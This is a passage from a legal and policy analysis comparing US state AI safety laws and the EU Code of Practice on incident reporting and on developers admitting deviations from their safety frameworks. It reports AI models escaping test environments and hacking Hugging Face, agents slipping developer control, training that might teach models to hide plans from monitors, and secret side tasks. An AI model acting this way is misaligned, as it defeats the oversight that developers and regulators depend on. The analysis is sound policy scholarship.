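| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened |
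| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed giving New York developers 15 days to report, as California does, and requiring reports only for incidents that had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours and added the "reasonable belief" test.

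When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer finds records on March 1 that give it good reason to believe an incident has happened, and confirms this on March 20. The report would be due by March 4 in New York and Illinois. If California's period starts only at confirmation, as Route Fifty's description implies, the developer would have until April 4 there. A slow investigation would then postpone the deadline in California but not in the other two states.

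The reports can be very short. The states' reporting systems cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list details such a report would leave out, including how well the developer had secured the test environment, what instructions and incentives the model had, and how long the developer took to notice. Outside experts demanded much the same details from OpenAI in July 2026, and a mandatory report would not have had to include them either.

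All three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. The yearly summaries to the governor and legislature contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that readers may still be able to guess which company an entry describes.

Reporting a lapse confidentially instead of admitting it publicly protects a developer from publicity more reliably than from legal trouble, because confidential reports can still reach the officials who enforce the law. Illinois's attorney general, who alone can sue over violations, receives every report directly. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, and California's may share them with other state agencies, the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

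Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could tell the state about an incident that the developer had not disclosed. However, the states are required to review only developers' reports.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was injured and the monetary harm was limited, so only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined each of its elements.

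They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have used any available means to solve the task, and public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is hard to define for an AI agent, especially if the definition depends on the agent's intentions.

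The exception for evaluations probably did not apply. The break-in happened during a test, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI did not intend the test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accepted that autonomous hacking ability makes a model's actions potentially more harmful, but noted that most capability improvements do the same. They considered this breach far removed from an event that kills dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars of property. Because an incident must meet every requirement to be reportable, they concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report this one.

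California said that the hack by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. There is a reasonable argument for a broader reading of the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models carried out such an attack and evaded OpenAI's control. A model that can find an unknown software flaw and break into a company for days before its developer notices might be able to do far more damage to a hospital or a power grid.

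Anthropic's three break-ins fit the definition even less well, because Claude reached the internet through a connection that was already open and had less need to deceive anyone. Even if both companies' incidents had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would not have made either company disclose sooner, since OpenAI published one day after recognising its role and Anthropic six days after. Under the 72-hour rule, Anthropic would have had to tell the state by about July 27, three days before it published.

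Later evidence suggests that the definition leaves out many losses of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. A loss of control that injures nobody falls outside the third category, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of these events as critical safety incidents.

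Arnold and Llerena also criticise the law for making the duty to report depend on facts that a developer may need a long investigation to establish, such as whether a model was deceiving it or how much the danger has grown. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois eases this problem because the developer doesn't need proof, though it still needs grounds to believe that every element is present.

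SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI's disclosure. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A narrow reporting duty leaves this disclosure penalty in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company that has already disclosed its own incident has something to gain from a rule that also binds its rivals. Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

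### Late tests and training errors

A dangerous-capability test that runs three days late is much easier to classify. It is not a reportable incident under any of the four categories, and would not be even if it ran three months late, because each category requires either serious harm or deception by a model. A late test is a deviation by the company and involves neither. A developer could skip a whole round of tests and have no incident to report, although it might then face a fine for breaking its own framework.

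The training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, which exposed models' chains of thought to graders, are not reportable either, because the developers made these mistakes themselves, without any deception by a model. Such an error might teach a model to leave its plans out of its reasoning, and the model might later use this habit to get past the developer's monitoring in ordinary work. That deception could be reportable if it also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the training error still would not be.

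Claude Mythos Preview's occasional success at secret side tasks doesn't count as an incident either. Anthropic ran that test to see whether the model could act in secret, so the exception for evaluations applies.

When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The law does not explicitly require the developer to list steps it missed, though a misleading account of its compliance could break the separate rule against false statements.

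The rules on policy changes are stricter. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that extends its testing interval from three months to six may therefore have to justify the change publicly, while one that keeps the three-month rule and misses a deadline has no equivalent duty to disclose the failure. This is an odd result if the aim is for developers to keep strict rules and admit when they break them.

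### Summaries of internal risk assessments

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. New York and Illinois have similar rules, but the state must agree to any other schedule.

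This duty could alert the state to a lapse before anyone is hurt, for example if an assessment found that staff were using a powerful model without adequate monitoring. However, the developer has to summarise only the assessment, and the provision does not specifically require the summary to mention whether the assessment was late.

The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and officials must restrict access to them. New York expressly allows officials to pass both the summaries and incident reports to other parts of government. The equivalent provisions in California and Illinois cover incident reports but do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that a surprising finding about an unreleased model is of little use if it stays inside one state agency, particularly when it concerns national security.

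They also see a risk that the duty will discourage the risk assessments it is meant to reveal. If a company has to report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. For example, if two developers use equally dangerous models internally, the one that studies the danger carefully has to send the state a worrying summary every quarter, while the one that does no assessment has nothing to summarise.

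SB 53 partly guards against this. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must then follow that framework. A company that promises monthly assessments and then stops doing them has broken the law. The summaries are also confidential, so an unflattering one does a developer less harm than a public admission would. But each developer writes its own framework, so one that wants to send the state little bad news can promise fewer or less thorough assessments from the start.

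## When an admission proves a violation of California, New York or Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois all require a large developer to follow its own safety framework. Running a test three days later than the framework requires can therefore be illegal, even though it isn't a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report to the state. A developer that admits such a deviation gives the state most of the evidence it needs for a fine.

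### Four ways to violate SB 53

The California Legislature made large developers liable to a fine if they do any of the following:

1. fail to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produce one that doesn't meet the law's requirements;
2. make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models, about how they manage that risk, or about their compliance with their own framework;
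3. fail to report a critical safety incident;
4. fail to comply with their own framework.

Fines under SB 53 depend on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, so a rival, customer or advocacy group that spots a violation can only complain. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so the state might treat a late test that covered two models as one violation or two.

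The word "materially" limits the rule on false statements but not the rule on following the framework. Read literally, the rules prohibit any departure from the framework, however small, but only significant false statements.

SB 53 also excuses a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers only statements. Suppose a developer honestly misreads its own testing schedule, tests late, and tells the public that it is on schedule. If the misreading was reasonable, the exception excuses the statement, but the late test is still a violation. SB 53 does not exempt deviations that were harmless, quickly corrected or self-reported. The Attorney General can consider such facts when deciding whether to sue and how large a penalty to seek, but a developer deciding whether to publish can't rely on the Attorney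 General to do so.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act has a higher maximum fine for repeat offenders. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, the attorney general brings the case.

In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can sue under the act. The main difference from California is that Illinois requires a yearly audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. From 2028, the Illinois audits will cover material deviations that the developer has not admitted, which will make silence less attractive.

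The laws also take effect at different times. A developer that misses one of its own deadlines in mid-2027 would violate New York's law and California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It probably wouldn't violate the Illinois act, because developers don't have to publish a framework there until 2028.

Federal officials have tried to stop states from regulating frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, but they have not yet limited any of the three laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The White House asked Congress again in March 2026 to override state AI laws, but Illinois enacted its law four months later. A comprehensive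 AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support was still before Congress in mid-November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. That option covers only incident reports, so a developer that used it would still have to follow its own framework.

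### A test three days late

Suppose a large developer's framework promises a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months, and one round finishes three days late. SB 53 is in force and the delay harms nobody. The developer can say nothing, admit the delay, or announce that it has fully complied with its framework.

| | Silence | Public admission | False claim of full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
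| Is the late test a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What can the state prove from the developer's publications? | Probably nothing | The delay | Nothing, unless the delay comes out |
| Is there a second violation? | No | No | Yes, if the claim is materially false and the exception doesn't apply |
| Highest possible fine | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The developer has broken the law in every column. An admission adds no violation, but it supplies the proof.

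A false claim is an additional violation, though the state would have to show that a three-day error was material. The developer could also argue that it believed its claim. That argument is fairly strong if the developer checked its records and missed the delay, but weak if it never checked, because a confident claim made without checking is hard to call reasonable.

Few people would expect a court to impose the maximum fine for a harmless delay. Suppose instead that it would fine the developer $50,000 for the late test and $500,000 for lying about it, that the state would sue over every case it could prove, and that *p* is the probability that the delay comes out without an admission. The developer's expected fines are then *p* × $50,000 if it stays silent, $50,000 if it admits the delay, and *p* × $550,000 if it lies.

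| Chance that the delay comes out | Silence | Public admission | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,500 | $50,000 | $27,500 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $50,000 | $275,000 |

If the chance of exposure is above about 9%, the developer expects to pay less for admitting than for lying. Unless exposure is certain, though, it expects to pay less for staying silent than for admitting. The law therefore discourages lying about a deviation but adds to the disclosure penalty. The Attorney General could remove most of that addition by declining to sue over small deviations that developers admit, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

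A developer that stays silent about a lapse can also end up making a false claim, for example if an employee writes in the next model's system card that testing took place on schedule.

The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for the largest companies. It is 0.002% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. For the smallest large developers, with revenue just above $500 million, it is still only 0.2%. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the cap with an earlier proposal for fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

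The fine is thus a small part of A, the break-even rule's term for the cost of admitting. A company with OpenAI's revenue has more reason to worry about a public finding that it broke a safety law, and about how other plaintiffs might use its admission.

When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had run tests late, following its policy was voluntary, so the admission did not prove a violation of these laws. The admission is still the clearest example of a developer listing its own deviations, but it is weak evidence of what a developer would do now.

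### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. The Midas Project interpreted the classification as also requiring safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

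OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

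The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since the company acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and its previous model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Another weakness in OpenAI's position is that it assumed the worst when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but accepted the more convenient answer when its tests for autonomy were also inconclusive. Still, indirect tests and expert opinion are some evidence, and OpenAI may have had much better grounds for doubting the model's autonomy than for doubting its hacking ability.

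Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release. According to Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also rejected the claim of ambiguity.

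OpenAI had good legal reason to defend its reading of its framework. Admitting that it had misunderstood the framework would have supplied proof of a violation, and the good-faith exception would not have excused the missing safeguards. By calling the text ambiguous, OpenAI could argue that it had not deviated at all. But its claim to have complied is itself a statement about compliance. If a court found that statement materially false, OpenAI would need to show that it had been reasonable, which would be easier if the framework really was unclear.

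After the Hugging Face break-in in July, some experts again questioned OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment, this time for models its own staff use on a large scale, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026).

### Missing risk tiers

The second accusation, in September, concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code of Practice. The framework has risk tiers for hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

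According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised in this framework to assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September, and counted at least three violations in 2026. The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, or about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

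OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and put Astra in the highest category for hacking, "critical".

That answer is reasonable for hacking, where a reader can at least find an assessment under another name, but poor for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. If it assigned one for loss of control, SB 53 probably required it to publish that tier as part of summarising its assessment results. If it assigned none, it appears to have broken the promise that Forlini describes. The case is less clear for the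 manipulation tier in California, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

### What the state has done

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By late September it had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It has not announced a fine over either of the Midas Project's accusations.

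In a November lawsuit over the break-in and other losses of control, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The lawsuit's title page cites unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. One reason may be that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky testing, as Barmann reports, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

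The Midas Project based both accusations on a comparison of OpenAI's framework with its system cards, without a leak or an admission. For deviations that such a comparison reveals, *p* is already fairly high, so a developer gains less by staying silent. However, a reader can detect the late test only if the developer publishes the dates of its tests. The February dispute also shows that an accusation settles little when the company denies the violation. Ten months later, the public still has no official ruling on what OpenAI's framework required.

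### Whether liability makes developers say less about risk

One forum commenter predicted that the rule on false statements would lead developers to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk. The prediction is plausible. Every detail about testing also gives a watchdog something to compare with the framework, so a developer's lawyers might cut whatever the law doesn't require.

California's November complaint gives this prediction some support. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control. That accusation should mainly discourage false reassurance. But the state also argues that OpenAI knew the danger, citing nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks. A lawyer who reads the complaint might advise a client to publish fewer warnings as well as fewer reassurances. However, the suit relies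 on older laws, so repealing SB 53 would not remove the risk that a company's warnings will be used against it.

There is stronger evidence against the prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted their chain-of-thought training errors in the spring of 2026, when SB 53 was already in force and they had no duty to report them. OpenAI's July disclosure was also voluntary, although Hugging Face had already published its own account of the incident. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI became the first major developer to seek changes to the law, including one that would extend it to models still in training or evaluation. A company that had found it dangerous to publish information about risk would be unlikely to ask for a stronger law.

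The law also lets a developer remove details from its framework and risk summaries only for reasons such as trade secrets or security. The developer must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The September accusation against OpenAI was about an omission, so saying less can also expose a company to a claim.

No published study appears to have compared system cards from before and after SB 53 took effect. The admissions of 2026 show that developers still admit technical errors under the law, but they provide little evidence about deviations from developers' promises, which SB 53 punishes directly. Few admissions of such deviations could mean either that developers have become quieter about them or that they have kept their promises.

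### Whether liability makes frameworks vaguer

A developer can also protect itself by promising less in its framework. A three-day delay violates a commitment to run tests "every three months", but a delay of several months may not violate a commitment to run them "at appropriate intervals".

The incentive affects careful developers too, because a developer that promises more is more likely to break the law even if it is just as reliable. Suppose one developer makes 40 precise promises, another makes 5, each promise falls due four times a year, and both keep their promises 99% of the time. The first could violate its framework 160 times a year, and the second 20 times. The probability of at least one violation in a year is 1 − 0.99^160 ≈ 80% for the first and 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% for the second.

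Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the best evidence that this incentive matters. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI also has two documents, and says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI published its second document three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, although the need to satisfy the EU Code would also explain the timing.

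A developer can be more candid if it keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework. If it promises quarterly tests only in the voluntary policy, it can admit that one was late without proving that it violated the framework. It still could not safely lie about the voluntary policy, because SB 53 forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But the legal framework then contains few promises worth enforcing. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow. The same problem could weaken the Illinois audits.

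But frameworks were vague before they were legally binding. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and many expected elements were missing or underspecified. The study came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect, so it could serve as a baseline if someone scored the current frameworks the same way.

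Commercial pressure also weakens frameworks, even without legal penalties. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also pointed to competitors. Neither explanation depends on the risk of a fine, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a model.

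OpenAI's newer framework, written for regulators, is evidence against the prediction. It added a category for loss of control, with numbered tiers, that the Midas Project couldn't find in the company's voluntary policy, so it was more specific at least on that risk. That detail then let the Midas Project accuse OpenAI of three violations. If OpenAI's next version has fewer numbered tiers, that would be good evidence for the prediction.

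Two of Gallagher's other examples suggest why a developer might prefer vague terms to numerical limits. In August 2025, before SB 53 was signed, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and it had to argue that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later that it had run additional ones. xAI's model was clearly over the limit, but to show that Google had broken its rule, a critic would first have to establish what "meaningful"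 and "material" meant.

SB 53 does little to prevent vague wording. It lists ten topics that a framework has to cover, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and manages risks from internal use, but it leaves the content of each to the developer. A company that weakens its framework has to justify the change publicly, but no official has to approve it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended this flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know the best standards. Gallagher partly accepts this argument.

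California can still ask for more detailed frameworks. Ziosi and her co-authors include the level of detail among the choices the state faces as it implements the law. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). If those rules set a minimum testing schedule, for example, a developer could no longer avoid a violation by promising to test "at appropriate intervals". The developer would then have fewer reasons to write a vague framework, but would still expect a smaller fine for hiding a late test than for admitting one.

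## What the EU Code of Practice does with admitted deviations

A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice agrees to list its own deviations at least once a year, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly require. But the list goes into an internal assessment, which the Code doesn't require the developer to publish or send to a regulator.

### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

The binding rules are in the EU's AI Act. The strictest ones cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic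 risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It does not require developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

Developers can rely on the Code to show that they are meeting these duties. The European Commission says that the Code "does not impose obligations" of its own, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission suggests that such developers compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

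The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either, so five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have signed the chapter.

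Signing the Code makes a developer's dealings with the regulator easier. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in the chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

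### Where a signatory reports on itself

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers these models. Signatories promise to carry out the measures in their own frameworks. They also promise to assess each framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think that something has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it. The assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last one. "Any" includes trivial cases, such as a test that ran three days late. If the developer might miss more deadlines, it must also write a plan to fix the problem.

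People outside the company may never read the assessment. Signatories must give the AI Office their full framework, and any update to it, within five business days of approving it, but the chapter has no such rule for the assessment. The AI Office can ask for evidence that a signatory is following the chapter, which would presumably include the assessment. It might also learn of a deviation through a framework update. If a developer reacts to a late test by lengthening the interval between tests, as Anthropic did in 2024, the update must include a note on how and why the framework changed. A developer that keeps the strict rule and misses it again has no update to send, which is the same odd result as in California.

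Signatories must also give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model. It explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, sets out the relevant test results and methods, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A slightly late test would rarely require an update, but a training error that exposed the chain of thought could if the developer's case relied on reading the model's reasoning. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's case for its models did not rely much on reading their reasoning, so Anthropic could argue that even its 8% error required no update.

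Serious incidents have the firmest deadlines. A signatory must send an initial report within the following number of days after it becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
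| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report a harm if it suspects that its model is reasonably likely to have caused it. Unlike the three US state laws, the chapter covers a serious cyberattack even if nobody is hurt and the model deceives no one.

The Code also requires much more detail than the "short and plain statement" in the US systems. The initial report must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events. A final report, due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident, must also analyze the root causes, including any safeguards that failed.

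The public gets much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The chapter doesn't require them to publish anything from their framework assessments or incident reports. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged when the Code came out that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute.

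| Document | What it reveals about a lapse | When the AI Office sees it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework assessment | Every failure to follow the framework, with reasons | Probably only if it asks | Nothing |
| Framework update | How and why the rules changed | Within 5 business days | A summary, where necessary |
| Model report | Weaknesses in tests and safeguards | By the model's release | A summary, where necessary |
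| Serious-incident report | Harm, causes and failed safeguards | Within 2 to 15 days | Nothing |

Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of what signatories send to the AI Office. Incident reports may also go to national authorities.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

In the chapter's preamble, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Filing a report should therefore not in itself count as proof of fault. But the preamble doesn't require the regulator to ignore the facts in the report. It also doesn't mention the framework assessment, in which a developer does state that it broke its own rules.

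The law firm act legal compares the principle to EU data-protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a sanction. Its *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice.

Confidentiality has limits too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for imposing fines, protects business secrets but lets the Commission use and disclose information "necessary to prove an infringement". The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, so a report could contribute to a fine long after the developer filed it.

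Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had formal powers to demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, and make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

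The Commission must also meet conditions that SB 53 lacks. It can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so a mistake that a careful company could also have made should not lead to a fine. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

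A signatory that finishes a round of tests three days late has broken the Code, because it failed to carry out a measure in its framework, but it has probably not broken the Act. The Commission would have to show that the delay left the developer without adequate testing or risk assessment. A harmless three-day delay is unlikely to do that, though skipping the whole round before a release might.

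The main legal difference between the EU Code and the US state laws is that the state laws make failure to follow the framework a violation in itself, while in the EU an admission that a test ran late proves only a breach of a voluntary commitment. The admission still hurts the developer's legal position a little, because a signatory relies on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and each deviation weakens that argument. A developer can also follow the Code and still break the Act. Meta has not signed the Code, so it can break only the Act.

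Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine. It does not offer lower fines to developers that report their own failures, although the Commission could take a prompt report into account when it decides what is proportionate.

Misleading the regulator is much riskier than running a test late. Under the same 3% ceiling, the Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Suppose the AI Office asks a developer to list its deviations over the past year, and one of them was a late test. As invented figures, suppose the fine is €100,000 for the late test, if the Commission can treat it as an infringement at all, and a further €10 million for leaving it off the list. Omitting the test then costs more on average than listing it if the chance of discovery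 is above about 1%.

A developer faces that calculation only when the AI Office asks. Until then, a developer that has recorded the late test in its internal assessment has kept its commitment under the Code, even if it has told no one. If expected fines are the only consideration, its best option is to record the deviation, wait, and answer truthfully if asked.

Routine requests for framework assessments would weaken this incentive to wait. In Dye's disclosure model, companies can withhold bad news because outsiders don't know whether the companies have looked for any. The AI Office knows that every signatory has promised to look, and it could ask them all for the results. Each developer would then have to disclose its deviations to the Office or risk a fine. The public still couldn't tell a clean assessment from a bad one.

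### How strictly the Commission treats signatories

The Commission promised that during the Code's first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. A contributor to Tech Policy Press described this grace period as an inducement to sign, at a time when the Commission badly needed support for the Code. The Commission said that after that year it would enforce full compliance with the AI Act's obligations, with fines.

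The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice", and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient. A developer that voluntarily discloses a minor deviation can therefore expect discussions before any fine, but the Commission has not promised this.

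Limited staff may also restrain the AI Office. The unit with the new powers had 36 people just before those powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38. The chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. A small staff makes the office less likely to request a particular assessment or check it closely. The Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool, which employees can use to report what an assessment omits.

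### Whether developers had to report the summer's break-ins

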